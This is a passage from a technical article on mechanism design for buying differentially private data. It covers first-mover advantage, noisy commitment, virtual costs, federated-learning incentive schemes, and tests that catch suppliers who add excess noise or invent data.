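With two followers, moving first can hurt the buyer even if it announces the choice it would have made anyway. Suppose two clinics exchange patient records, and each gains 1 if they use the same file format. A buyer has to build its training system for format 1 or format 2. The data is worth 10 to the buyer if both clinics use the format it built for, and nothing otherwise.

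The simultaneous game has two pure equilibria, with everyone on format 1 or everyone on format 2, and the buyer gets 10 in both. If the buyer instead leads and announces format 1, the clinics may still both use format 2, because they care only about matching each other, and the buyer then gets nothing. That outcome is not an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because the buyer would switch to format 2. A buyer who leads cannot switch, so this buyer would do best to wait and see which format the clinics use.

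As in the game where the buyer paid only if both supplied, an unconditional payment to one supplier fixes this. The buyer only needs to promise one clinic 1.01 for using format 1, and keeps 8.99.

An offer of money is safer for the buyer than an announcement like this one. If suppliers only lose by sharing, their only response to an offer of no payment is to supply no data, which is also what the buyer gets without commitment. A buyer who judges each offer by its worst equilibrium therefore can't do worse by leading. This holds even when it offers to pay two suppliers only if both supply data, and so gets nothing if neither does. The guarantee is weaker when suppliers want the model themselves, because even an offer of no payment can have several equilibria.

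### When suppliers misread the offer

The theorem also assumes that suppliers see the offer exactly as the buyer made it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the first-mover advantage.

Suppose data is worth 10 to a buyer and costs its one supplier 1 in lost privacy. The buyer can offer to pay 3 or 0 on delivery. If the supplier sees the offer perfectly, the buyer offers 3 and the supplier delivers, so the buyer gains 7 and the supplier gains 2.

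Now suppose an intermediary passes on the offer and gets it wrong 1 percent of the time. If the supplier is certain that the buyer offers 3, it will treat a message of 0 as a mistake and deliver anyway. But then the buyer can offer 0 and gain 10 instead of 7, so always offering 3 can't be an equilibrium. The only pure equilibrium is an offer of 0 that the supplier refuses whatever the message says, which is also the outcome without commitment.

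*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* shows that this conclusion depends on ruling out randomisation. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg one, and a theory of equilibrium selection picks it. The data example has a similar mixed equilibrium, in which the buyer offers 3 about 98 percent of the time. The supplier always delivers when it sees a 3 and delivers about 70 percent of the time when it sees a 0, because a third of the zeros are mistakes. The buyer gains 6.98 on average, almost the full 7.

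Laboratory evidence also favours the leader. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, people played four versions of a game similar to Bagwell's, each with a different signal quality. The paper reports no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

*Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) studies a contest in which the second player can buy a more or less precise signal of the first player's move. The contest has a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment, and in that equilibrium the first mover always earns more than in the standard sequential contest. Because the players compete with each other, in a reward pool the result would apply to a supplier who commits early, not to the buyer.

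Suppliers are unlikely to misread a price in a signed contract. They are more likely to misread promises they can't easily observe, such as the true chance of an audit, the noise that a learner says it will add, or a payment rule that depends on how much each supplier's data improved the model.

### When the follower does better

A player can do better by moving first than by moving at the same time as its rival, and better still by moving second. Esther Gal-Or and others showed in the 1980s that this happens when firms compete on price. *Endogenous price leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 2004) gives formulas for two sellers of similar products, and the same formulas describe two buyers who compete for the same clinics.

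Suppose each of two firms values data at 5 per unit of privacy budget. A firm that pays $p_i$ per unit while its rival pays $p_j$ receives a budget of $p_i-0.8p_j$, so its profit is $(5-p_i)(p_i-0.8p_j)$.

| The firm posts its price | Price | Budget bought | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time as its rival | 4.17 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| First | 3.97 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Second | 4.09 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

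The firm that goes first sets a lower price than it would if both firms moved at the same time, because it knows that its rival will then lower its own. The rival does so, but still offers slightly more than the leader and gets more of the data. Both firms prefer moving in turn to moving at the same time, and each would rather go second. The clinics would prefer the firms to move at the same time, because both prices are lower when one firm leads.

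Van Damme and Hurkens also asked which firm would lead if each could either commit early or wait. They used risk dominance, which selects the less risky equilibrium when players don't know which one the others expect. The seller with lower costs leads, because the other one gains more from waiting. Among data buyers, the firm that values the data more corresponds to the low-cost seller. When firms compete on quantity instead, leading is typically the best position and following the worst. As van Damme and Hurkens note, von Stackelberg saw that both firms may want the same role, which leaves no stable outcome.

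Moving first can hurt a buyer when a second firm wants the same data. A single buyer doesn't have this problem, because its suppliers don't compete with it.

A rival can also learn from what a leader does. In *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (Gal-Or, 1987), a firm with private information about demand chooses its output first. It cuts its output to suggest that demand is low, but the follower can still work out what the leader knows unless that information is worthless. The follower ends up better off than the leader in a wide range of cases. A hospital chain that bids high for a new kind of patient record might show its competitors that the records are valuable. With a posted price and quadratic costs, each supplier sells $p/2c_i$ however much the data is worth to the buyer, so revealing that value to suppliers does not hurt the buyer.

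### When the suppliers set the price

In some data markets, the buyer does not move first. Zhang and colleagues describe a model of a big data market in which the data provider sets the price and the user then decides how much to buy. In *Optimal pricing approaches for data markets* (2026), whose model has no privacy noise, a data exchange first sets its commission rates, suppliers then set their unit prices, and the buyer moves third.

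In the three-clinic example, the change of order leaves the firm worse off. Suppose the clinics sell jointly and name a price $p$. The firm minimises $A/P+pP$, so it buys $P=\sqrt{A/p}$ and its total cost is $2\sqrt{Ap}$. Quadrupling the price only halves the amount the firm buys, so its payment to the clinics rises with the price. The clinics therefore raise the price until the firm's total cost reaches 40, the point at which it is about to give up on the model.

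| Who sets the price | Price | Total budget | Firm's cost | Clinics' combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can commit | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| The firm | 2 | 4 | 24 | 4 |
| Supply and demand | 2.52 | 5.04 | 25.4 | 6.3 |
| The clinics, jointly | 6.25 | 3.2 | 40 | 17.4 |

The third row is a benchmark for many small suppliers, where the price settles so that the clinics want to sell exactly what the firm wants to buy. Leading saves the firm only 6 percent compared with that benchmark, but 40 percent compared with clinics that sell as a group. Setting the price is therefore worth much more to a buyer whose suppliers might band together than to one whose suppliers compete.

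A buyer who moves last also does better when several sellers offer similar data. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) models online platforms that choose how much noise to add to a user's data before selling it. The user then decides which platforms to join, the platforms set their prices, and a buyer such as an advertiser decides whose data to buy. Because the platforms' data overlaps, each can charge only for what its data adds to the rest. If either of two platforms' data is worth 10 alone and both together are worth 14, each platform can charge 4, and the buyer gains 6. With a single platform, the buyer pays 10 and gains nothing.

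Adding platforms raises the buyer's utility and total welfare but doesn't necessarily help the user. When the buyer values the data highly, every platform enters the market, and with two platforms a privacy-conscious user gets zero utility. A platform may even promise more noise than the user requires, so that the user drops its rivals and the buyer has to get the data from that platform alone.

Pandey, Pinson and Popovski (2023), in *Privacy-Aware Data Acquisition under Data Similarity in Regression Markets*, also study owners of similar data, but there the buyer leads in the usual way. It announces a price and a requested $\varepsilon$, and each owner joins or stays out. An owner's payoff is the value of taking part minus a linear privacy cost and a further cost for information leaking through other people's similar data. This second cost grows as more owners join, which makes joining less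 attractive. Each offer therefore leads to one equilibrium rate of participation, so the uniqueness condition in the leader's theorem holds.

Pandey and colleagues simulated one buyer and three data owners. When the buyer raised its requested $\varepsilon$ from about 2.3 to 4.1, owners who wanted more privacy left and the buyer's payoff fell. The simulations compare different ways to divide the payment, so they don't measure how much the buyer gains or loses by moving first.

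The buyer's payoff in that model would make it hard to measure anyway. With the parameters used in the simulations, it is

$$L\,\big[\ln(1+0.45\,\varepsilon p)\big]^{0.4}-pN,$$

where $L$ measures the accuracy gained and $N$ is the number of owners taking part. The first term rises with the price itself, even if the data stays the same, and it rises infinitely fast at $p=0$. A buyer with this payoff would choose to pay for data it already had, so the hold-up problem disappears by assumption.

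### When a market maker leads

The buyer in *Privacy Data Pricing* responds to the market maker's price by choosing a noise variance $\sigma$ of at least $\sigma_{\min}$. An answer is worth $A/\sqrt\sigma$ to the buyer, where $A$ measures the importance of the question. The market maker has to pay the data owners $\Gamma/\sqrt\sigma$ for their lost privacy. The price is proportional to $1/\sigma$, but never lower than the owners' compensation.

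The result depends on how $A$ compares with $\Gamma$:

- If $A\ge2\Gamma$, the buyer chooses the most precise answer available and pays $A/(2\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}})$, half of what it is worth. The market maker keeps what is left after paying the owners.
- If $\Gamma<A<2\Gamma$, trade takes place but the market maker earns nothing at any price.
- If $A\le\Gamma$, the answer isn't worth the owners' privacy and nobody trades.

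In the middle case, the market maker gets the same payoff whatever price it sets, but the buyer's payoff depends on the price. With $A=1.5$, $\Gamma=1$ and $\sigma_{\min}=1$, the buyer gains 0.5 if the price is low enough and almost nothing if it is very high.

When the answer is valuable, the market maker's gain depends on the shape of the price. In the paper, the market maker can also charge the original price raised to a power between ½ and 1. Substituting the paper's equilibrium into the payoffs shows that the buyer then pays a fraction of the answer's value equal to 1 divided by twice that power. The table uses $A=5$, $\Gamma=1$ and $\sigma_{\min}=1$, so the owners receive 1 in every row.

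| Power | Buyer pays | Market maker's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.75 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| Just above 0.5 | almost 5 | almost 4 | almost 0 |

The researchers found the same rise in profit as the power falls. The market maker earns more because a flatter price gives it a larger share of the same value. The researchers credit the rise to buyers choosing more precise answers, but in their own solution the buyer chooses $\sigma_{\min}$ whatever the power is. If the buyer led instead and could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of slightly more than 1 for the most precise answer, it would keep almost 4 and the market maker would roughly break even.

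The paper also states the leader's problem as choosing the best price for a given $\sigma$. That problem has no solution, because once the buyer has fixed the precision, the market maker's profit rises with the price without limit. The proof avoids this mistake by letting the buyer respond to each price, which gives the market maker a reason to stop raising the price.

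## When costs are hidden and noise cannot be checked

Personal offers were the firm's cheapest way to buy from the three clinics, but the firm had to know each clinic's privacy cost. Suppose it has to ask the clinics instead. The true costs are $c=0.5$, 1 and 1. The first clinic is offered 3.17 for a budget of 2.52, which only just covers its loss of privacy. A clinic with a cost of 1 is offered 1.59 for a budget of 1.26. If the first clinic takes that offer instead, it loses 0.79 in privacy and keeps the other 0.79. If it claims a cost of 1 before the firm works out its offers, the firm recalculates all three and the clinic gains 1.16.

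The other clinics can exaggerate too. If each makes the claim that pays best given the others' claims, the first clinic claims a cost of 1.69 and the other two claim 2.60. The firm then pays 9.1 and loses 18.2 to error, for a total cost of 27.3, which is 14 percent more than at the best posted price.

### What an honest report costs

The buyer can get a supplier to reveal its true cost by making sure it earns at least as much from telling the truth as from lying. Suppose a single clinic's cost is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, with the stakes $A$ still at 64. The firm posts two deals and lets the clinic choose. The deal for a clinic with a cost of 1 pays $\rho^2$ for a budget of $\rho$, which just covers its privacy cost. A clinic with a cost of 0.5 could take that deal and keep $0.5\rho^2$ after its privacy cost, so the deal meant for it has to leave it at least as much.

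Each extra unit of $\rho^2$ in the high-cost deal therefore raises the firm's payment by 1 if the clinic's cost is 1, and by 0.5 if the clinic's cost is 0.5. Since the two cases are equally likely, the firm should treat a cost of 1 as if it were 1.5, which economists call the virtual cost.

| | Clinic's cost | Budget | Payment | Clinic's gain | Firm's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm knows the cost | 0.5 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 0 | 24.00 |
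| Firm knows the cost | 1 | 3.17 | 10.08 | 0 | 30.24 |
| Cost is hidden | 0.5 | 4.00 | 11.85 | 3.85 | 27.85 |
| Cost is hidden | 1 | 2.77 | 7.69 | 0 | 30.77 |

On average, the firm's total cost is 27.1 when it knows the clinic's cost and 29.3 when it doesn't. If the firm believed whatever the clinic reported, the clinic would always claim a cost of 1 and the firm's total cost would always be 30.2. The firm buys less from the high-cost clinic than it would with full information, because a smaller deal gives a low-cost clinic less reason to claim a high cost.

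When costs can take any value in a range, the virtual cost is

$$\psi(c)=c+\frac{F(c)}{f(c)},$$

where $F(c)$ is the share of suppliers with a cost of at most $c$ and $f$ is the density of costs. If costs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, $\psi(c)=2c-1$, so the cheapest supplier has a virtual cost of 1 and the dearest has 3 instead of 2. If the privacy cost is linear, $c\,\varepsilon$, the payment that makes honesty optimal is

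$$c\,\varepsilon(c)+\int_c^\infty\varepsilon(z)\,dz .$$

The first term covers the supplier's privacy cost, and the second is the gain it keeps for having a low cost. The budget must never rise with the reported cost, and the virtual cost must rise with the true one. Uniform, exponential and normal distributions of costs meet the second condition. The buyer needs to know how costs are distributed, but not any one supplier's cost.

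### Who adds the noise

Roger Myerson developed this approach for auctions in 1981, and Fallah and colleagues adapted it to buying private data. In their model a platform wants to estimate an average. Each of $n$ people has one number, which equals the average plus individual variation with variance $V$. Their privacy costs are linear in $\varepsilon$, and everyone also benefits from an accurate estimate. The platform subtracts that benefit from what it pays, so it acts as if it valued accuracy $n+1$ times as much, once for itself and once for each user. It chooses the privacy levels that minimise

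$$(n+1)\times\text{error variance}+\sum_i\psi_i\,\varepsilon_i .$$

The payment formula can give a negative number, which the model's definition of a payment does not allow. A person whose data the platform leaves out may therefore have to pay for the estimate.

The best privacy levels depend heavily on whether the platform adds central noise to the combined average or each person adds local noise. The solutions below are for 100 people who each have a virtual cost of 1, with $V=\tfrac14$.

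| | Central noise | Local noise |
|---|---|---|
| People whose data the platform uses | 100 | 4 |
| Privacy budget $\varepsilon$ of each | 0.07 | 2.93 |
| Error variance | 0.039 | 0.121 |
| Sum of virtual costs | 7.4 | 11.7 |

With central noise, a person's $\varepsilon$ is proportional to the weight of their data in the average. Spreading the weight over more people costs the platform nothing and averages out their individual variation. With local noise, one person at $\varepsilon=2$ is worth as much as four at $\varepsilon=1$ and costs half as much as the four together, so the platform buys a high $\varepsilon$ from a few people. This happens because cost is linear in $\varepsilon$, and the effect would weaken if cost rose faster. The local privacy budgets here are also above $\varepsilon=1$, and Fallah and colleagues proved that their estimator is near optimal only up to that limit.

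They prove that the platform never does worse with central noise, because for any weighted average of locally noised data, there is a centrally noised one that gives everyone the same privacy with no more error. But individuals may prefer either system. A person whose virtual cost is slightly above everyone else's can drop out under local noise and lose no privacy, while the platform would still use their data under central noise.

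Fallah and colleagues illustrate the comparison with two people whose costs lie between 1 and 2. At these costs, the platform's central estimate has an error variance of at least 0.51, while each person's own number has a variance of 0.25, so neither person benefits from the estimate. With virtual costs of 1, people benefit only if there are at least seven of them. Fallah and colleagues also state that the central variance is never smaller than the local one, but the inequality should be reversed. If both people have a cost of 1, the variance is 0.51 with central noise and 0.63 with local noise.

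The forty clinics don't trust the firm with raw data, so the local column applies to them. Under that approach, the firm would buy heavily from a few clinics, whose patients would bear most of the privacy loss. Fallah and colleagues also assume that a person's privacy cost is unrelated to their data, and that people can lie about their costs but not their data.

### Choosing suppliers and payments together

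*JSAM* (Xu, Zhang and Huang, 2026) applies virtual costs to federated learning. Clients report how much they mind losing privacy. The server then sets how often it will select each client, how large a privacy budget each client sells, and a single payment to each for the whole of training. It must fix all of this in advance, because the noise a client needs depends on how many rounds it takes part in. Selecting some clients more often than others biases the model towards their data, so the server's objective includes a penalty for unequal selection as well as the error from noise and the total payment.

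The best selection rule excludes every client whose virtual cost is above a cut-off. It selects the rest equally often, except that the client with the lowest virtual cost also gets all the selections the excluded clients would have had. Xu and colleagues report that 41 of 100 clients take part when the server spends 3.45. By their formula, the client with the lowest virtual cost then gets at least 60 percent of all selections. The formula favors this client so heavily because the penalty depends on how much selection probability the server moves, not on which clients receive it. A real server would probably want to cap any one client's share, especially if clients hold different kinds of data.

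A client selected with probability $p_k$ and virtual cost $v_k$ sells a privacy budget proportional to $p_k^{2/3}/v_k^{1/3}$. If two clients are selected equally often and one has eight times the virtual cost, that client sells half as much. Xu and colleagues point out that the least sensitive clients may cost the server the most in total. In their solution, this can happen only with the single client that receives extra selections, because among clients selected equally often, the cost to the server rises with sensitivity.

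They tested the design by training image classifiers with 100 clients, 10 selected per round, for 1,000 rounds. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, when the server spends heavily. "Even" means every client has a similar mix of images, and "uneven" means each client has images from at most two of the ten classes.

| Method | Server's spending | Accuracy, even data | Accuracy, uneven data |
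|---|---|---|---|
| JSAM | 590.5 | 77.37% | 50.06% |
| Select everyone equally | 590.5 | 77.45% | 48.60% |
| JSAM with known costs | 417.6 | 77.66% | 44.27% |
| Cheapest 50 clients only | 341.3 | 75.35% | 48.79% |

At this level of spending, JSAM does about as well as selecting everyone equally, but it does better when the budget is small. Xu and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 8 percent over the other methods at spending below about 10, and of up to 15 percent over equal selection.

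Not knowing the clients' costs raised the server's spending by 41 percent, from 417.6 to 590.5. This increase follows from the formula, not from the training runs. Xu and colleagues drew the clients' sensitivities uniformly between 0 and 1, which makes every virtual cost exactly twice the true cost. When the server uses all clients equally, its optimal spending grows with the square root of costs, so doubling the costs multiplies spending by $\sqrt2$. The server also gets less for its money, because each client's privacy budget falls by 29 percent. The accuracy figures don't show this loss clearly, since the server that knew the costs had lower accuracy on the uneven data, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the randomness of the noise.

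### Doing without cost reports

A buyer can avoid the problem by posting a price instead of asking suppliers for their costs. The token scheme in *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* also avoids it, because suppliers gain nothing by choosing a privacy budget other than the one requested.

In the simplest version, the updated model costs $C$ tokens per round, and a client earns $C$ tokens only if its privacy budget is at least the requested level $\varepsilon_a$. Tokens expire after a round and a client must train on the latest model, so a client that chooses a budget below $\varepsilon_a$ can't buy the model and has to drop out. A client that chooses a higher budget loses more privacy and earns nothing extra. Every participating client therefore chooses exactly $\varepsilon_a$, and it stays as long as the model improvement from one more round is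 worth more to it than the privacy it loses.

That last condition limits how much the server can ask for, because improvements shrink as training goes on. In a simulation of 50 training rounds on handwritten digits with three clients, participation ended after round 10 at $\varepsilon=25$ and at round 42 at $\varepsilon=17$, but lasted throughout at $\varepsilon=15$. With ten clients at $\varepsilon=20$, participation ended at round 28 when all of them trained in every round. Training continued when they took turns in two groups of five, because each client then waits two rounds for an update and gains more from it.

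The researchers chose the value and cost functions, so the dropout points illustrate the mechanism but don't predict what real clients would accept. Even the level that lasted, $\varepsilon=15$, offers little privacy, because in one round it allows a change in the protected data to make an outcome more than three million times as likely. The server also has to find $\varepsilon_a$ by trial and error, and clients whose privacy costs are too high for that level leave.

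A buyer can also learn the best offer from experience. Personnat and colleagues study a leader who makes an offer to $n$ followers in each of $T$ rounds. Each follower's type, such as its privacy cost, is drawn anew each round from a distribution the leader doesn't know. They measure regret, the total payoff lost compared with always making the best offer.

If the leader sees the followers' types after each round, it can make whichever offer would have done best against the types seen so far. The regret over $T$ rounds then grows roughly as $\sqrt{LT}$, where $L$ is the number of basic actions the leader can mix between, and it barely depends on the number of followers. The leader only has to learn how well each offer does on average, which takes much less data than learning how likely each combination of types is. Forty clinics with two possible costs each, for example, have about a trillion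 combinations.

When costs are hidden, the buyer usually sees only what suppliers do, and the learning guarantee is far weaker. Suppose the buyer mixes between three prices, and each of forty clinics has two possible costs and three possible responses. Ignoring constant factors, the bound with visible costs becomes informative after about 26 rounds, while the bound with only visible actions needs about 27 billion. Learning may be much faster in practice than in the worst case, but the bounds don't guarantee it.

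Personnat and colleagues also assume that followers think only about the current round and don't affect one another. A posted price meets the second assumption, but a reward pool doesn't. Some of the bounds still hold when followers affect one another, if the leader sees their types and can compute their equilibrium. The bounds for a leader who sees only actions don't carry over.

### When a supplier overstates its budget

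All of these methods assume that suppliers add the noise they agreed to. At the best posted price, the first clinic gains 2 by honestly selling a privacy budget of 2. If it claims that budget but adds enough noise for a budget of 1, its gain rises to 3.5. The firm trusts the claim and gives the data too much weight, so its loss from error rises from 16 to 24. If the clinic makes up its numbers, it keeps the whole payment of 4.

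The token scheme paper argues that clients won't overstate $\varepsilon$, because there is no money at stake and a worse model would hurt them too. But its analysis assumes that the model's value doesn't change when a single client adds less noise. If the value also barely changes when a single client adds more noise, a client can claim $\varepsilon = 15$, use $\varepsilon = 1$ and lose almost nothing.

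A buyer cannot tell from a single noisy number how much noise the supplier added. The buyer needs something to compare the number with, either other suppliers' reports or the spread within the supplier's own data.

### Paying for agreement

Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, check each supplier's report against another supplier's. Suppliers collect data points from a normal distribution with an unknown mean, at a cost $c$ per point, and a broker sells the data to buyers who want to know the mean. A supplier might collect fewer points than the broker asked for and invent the rest, so the broker cuts each supplier's pay by $d$ times the squared gap between the average of its data and the average of another supplier's.

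Suppose the broker asks a contributor for $N$ points. If it collects only $m$, its average has variance $\sigma^2/m$, which adds $d\sigma^2/m$ to the expected cut. The contributor chooses $m$ to minimise $cm+d\sigma^2/m$, and setting $d=cN^2/\sigma^2$ makes $m=N$ the best choice. With $c=1$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $N=50$, $d$ is 2,500.

| Points collected | Collection cost | Expected cut from own error | Total |
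|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 125 |

The broker adds back the cut that an honest contributor should expect, so honesty costs nothing on average.

This method needs at least two sources, because a lone contributor can invent all its data undetected. For the same reason, no scheme can make honest collection the best choice whatever the others do. If the others collect nothing, a contributor can invent data without being caught. Chen and colleagues show that a single data point from a second contributor is enough. Their broker asks the contributor with the lowest cost for all the points but one, and the contributor with the second-lowest cost for the last. The total value of the market then falls short of the ideal only by the difference between the two contributors' costs per point. Chen and colleagues prove that no scheme with truthful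 reports in equilibrium can do better.

However, payments then become extremely variable. If one contributor collects 99 points and the other collects one, each at a cost of 1 per point, the first contributor's payment has a standard deviation of about 14,000, although it spends only 99. If they collect 50 each, the standard deviation is about 140. Chen and colleagues recommend dividing the work evenly when several contributors share the lowest cost, and this would also be wise when costs differ a little.

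Honest reporting also isn't the only equilibrium. If both contributors report the same invented number, the gap between their reports is zero, so their pay isn't cut, and neither has spent anything on collection. Neither gains by changing only its own report. This equilibrium pays both of them more than honesty does, while the buyers pay extra for worthless data.

The same rule can discourage excess privacy noise. Suppose a clinic with a privacy cost of $c\rho^2$ agrees to a budget of $\rho=1$, and $c=1$. Noise variance is proportional to $1/\rho$, so the firm can set the cut in pay to average $2/\rho$. The clinic then minimises $\rho^2+2/\rho$, which it does at the agreed $\rho=1$. This works only if the firm knows $c$, and Chen and colleagues likewise assume that the broker knows everyone's costs. But a mistake does limited damage, since a clinic whose true $c$ is 2 still delivers a budget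 of 0.79 instead of 1.

The method also assumes that all suppliers are measuring the same thing. If one clinic treats much sicker patients than the others, its honest readmission rate will differ from theirs and the rule will penalize it. The clinic could reduce the penalty by reporting a rate closer to the others', but that would hide the information that makes its data valuable.

### Testing the delivered data

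*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) checks the spread within a seller's own data. Each seller has a cost per sample and a variance, and the buyer knows neither. A higher variance means each sample carries less information. Sellers report both numbers, and the buyer picks the seller with the lowest price per unit of information, which is the reported cost multiplied by the reported variance. As in a second-price auction, the winner gets the runner-up's price per unit of information.

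Suppose seller A has a cost of 1 per sample and a variance of 4, and seller B has a cost of 3 and a variance of 3. Their scores, cost times variance, are 4 and 9. The buyer's loss is 3,600 times the variance of its estimate, plus what it pays. A wins with the lower score and receives 180 in total for 80 samples, for a profit of 100. The total payment doesn't depend on the variance A reports, but the number of samples does. If A claims a variance of 2, it still receives 180 but delivers only 40 samples, so its profit rises to 140 and the buyer's loss rises from 360 to 540.

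To prevent this, the buyer estimates the variance from the delivered samples and pays nothing if A fails the test. A fails the strict version whenever the estimate exceeds the claimed variance, and the lenient version only when the data rule out the claim with 95 percent confidence. The table shows A's expected profit if its samples are normally distributed.

| Variance that A claims (true value 4) | Samples delivered | No test | Strict test | Lenient test |
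|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 140 | −39 | −26 |
| 3 | 60 | 120 | −46 | 31 |
| 4 | 80 | 100 | 14 | 91 |
| 5 | 100 | 80 | 72 | 80 |

Both tests make big exaggerations unprofitable. But the strict test fails an honest seller almost half the time, so A would do best to claim a variance of about 5, compared with about 4.2 under the lenient test. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that when the buyer purchases many samples, each seller has a near-optimal report that slightly understates the quality of its data and slightly overstates its cost. Both distortions vanish as the sample grows, and so does the buyer's extra loss from not knowing the quality in advance.

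In Hu and colleagues' model, sellers can't change the quality of their data. But a clinic that adds its own noise could add a little extra after winning, and the lenient test would often miss it. The test also checks only the spread of the data, so a seller that invents 80 numbers with a variance of 4 around any average will pass 95 percent of the time without collecting any data. Hu and colleagues' test catches excess noise in real data, and Chen and colleagues' comparison catches invented data if the other source is honest, so a buyer worried about both problems needs both checks.

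### Signs of trouble and remedies

Overstated costs often contradict a supplier's earlier behaviour. A clinic with quadratic costs that sold a privacy budget of 2 at a posted price of 2 per unit has shown that its cost coefficient is 0.5, so a later claim of 1 is false unless something changed. Another sign is that reported costs rise soon after the buyer starts to base payments on them. The simplest remedy is to return to a posted price. A menu built on virtual costs is usually cheaper for the buyer, but it requires a good estimate of the cost distribution, which the buyer could base on past sales.

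JSAM and the reward pool both exclude suppliers with high costs, so suppliers with sensitive data may be missing even when the scheme works as designed. The buyer will notice their absence only if it tests the model separately on the kinds of patients those suppliers treat. It can then set aside part of its budget for those suppliers.

A buyer can look for excess noise by checking whether a supplier's reports stray too far from everyone else's. Suppose forty clinics with 1,000 patients each report monthly readmissions at $\rho=0.005$, and the true rate is 15 percent everywhere. An honest clinic's count typically varies by about 15 patients because of privacy noise and chance. The count from a clinic that secretly uses $\rho=0.0005$ varies by about 34. A rule that flags an honest clinic 5 percent of the time would catch this clinic 38 percent of the time using one month's reports and 96 percent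 of the time using ten months' reports. The buyer can then cut the clinic's weight, withhold part of its pay, or raise its chance of being audited. Xu and colleagues also mention ReFL, a reputation system designed to identify clients who inject too much noise into federated learning.

Honest reports differ by chance, so two suppliers whose numbers match month after month are probably copying each other or a shared guess. The buyer can make copying harder by waiting until everyone has reported, then choosing at random which supplier to compare each report with. It can also compare the reports with a small sample it collects itself, which removes the equilibrium in which everyone reports the same false number.

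## Repeating the offer over many training rounds

A firm that trains its model in rounds can announce a new price or reward before each one. A clinic that sells in every round loses more privacy each time, and it has to guess what its rivals will sell and what the firm will offer next.

### Privacy losses across rounds

Every update a clinic sends depends on the same patients, so the budgets of its updates add up. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Privacy-Aware Client Sampling in Federated Learning* (Yuan and Wang, 2024) proposes FedPCS, in which each client has a budget $\rho$ between 0.01 and 12 in every round. Its training runs last 20 to 120 rounds. The table shows the $\varepsilon$ that a patient's record reaches, with $\delta$ at one in a million, if the client sends an update in every round.

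| Budget $\rho$ per round | 1 round | 30 rounds | 120 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 4.4 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 71 | 201 |
| 12 | 38 | 501 | 1,722 |

Even a client that stays at the minimum for 120 rounds lets an event become up to about 11,000 times as likely. At the maximum, one round removes any real protection.

Because privacy loss adds up over rounds, a supplier may also want to sell less. FedPCS gives each client a quadratic privacy cost in each round, without counting losses from earlier rounds. Suppose a clinic's cost is $\rho^2$ for a privacy loss of $\rho$, and the firm pays 2 per unit of $\rho$ for 30 rounds. If each round has its own separate cost, the clinic sells 1 unit per round and gains 30 in total. But if the cost is the square of its total loss, selling those 30 units brings in 60 and costs it 900. A clinic that looks ahead therefore sells only 1 unit over the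 whole of training, a thirtieth of what the firm expects. If it knows that the price will rise, it waits and sells only in the round with the highest price.

With a linear cost, charging for each round separately gives the same total, so the problem disappears.

### A new reward pool in every round

Yuan and Wang use a linear cost in QI-DPFL, which repeats the one-shot reward pool. In round $t$ the server announces a reward $R_t$. A client's payoff in one round doesn't depend on any other round, so it responds as it would in the one-shot game. The server chooses all $T$ rewards to minimise

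$$\gamma\cdot\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}E_t+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi^{t-1}R_t .$$

Here $E_t$ is the convergence bound calculated with round $t$'s noise, $\gamma$ sets the weight of accuracy against money, and $\pi<1$ is a discount factor that makes later payments count for less. If clients' costs stay the same, the best reward is

$$R_t=\sqrt{\frac{A}{(1-\gamma)\,\pi^{t-1}}},$$

where $A$ collects the constants. The reward therefore rises by a factor of $1/\sqrt\pi$ each round. At the discount factors in the experiments, the last reward is 2.3 times the first on the MNIST data set, 3.9 times on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 times on EMNIST.

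Yuan and Wang say the reward rises because the server needs better data as training nears its end. But their formula gives the noise in every round the same weight, so the reward rises only because discounting makes later payments cheaper. A better argument for paying more later is that QI-DPFL trains with a fixed step size. For a bowl-shaped loss, later steps then gradually correct the errors from early noise, so late noise does more harm.

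The formula for clients' budgets also assumes that every selected client takes part, so the server needs the step from Hu and Gong's model that excludes clients whose costs are too high.

Another mistake is to add privacy budgets across clients instead of across rounds. Yuan and Wang sum the clients' budgets within a round and call the result the privacy budget of the global model. Clinics hold different patients, so a patient's loss in one round is at most their own clinic's budget. If forty clinics each sell 0.005 in each of 100 rounds, the sum over clinics is 0.2 per round, but a patient's total loss over the 100 rounds is 0.5.

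QI-DPFL selects clients before the game starts. Each client reports what share of its records falls into each class, and the server rejects those whose mix differs too much from that of the whole population. These reports carry no noise, so they fall outside the privacy budget, and a clinic would reveal its exact readmission rate.

Yuan and Wang tested QI-DPFL on MNIST and EMNIST (handwritten characters) for 30 rounds each and on CIFAR-10 for 80. They compared QI-DPFL, which uses both client selection and privacy noise, with ordinary federated learning and with versions that use only one of the two. They also compared its rewards with the largest possible reward and with random ones. They plot the results but don't state accuracy figures, cost figures or the number of clients in the text.

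QI-DPFL was about as accurate as training with selection and no noise, and more accurate than training with noise and no selection. Selection therefore explains most of its advantage. The clients' noise did little harm, so paying more to reduce it brought little benefit, which is why QI-DPFL matched the accuracy reached with the largest reward at a lower cost.

### Choosing clients by their budgets

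FedPCS pays a posted price $p_t$ per unit of budget instead of sharing a pool. Each round, the server selects $K$ of the $N$ clients, favouring those with larger budgets. Client $i$'s chance in a single draw is $x_i^t=\rho_i^t/\sum_j\rho_j^t$, and its payoff is

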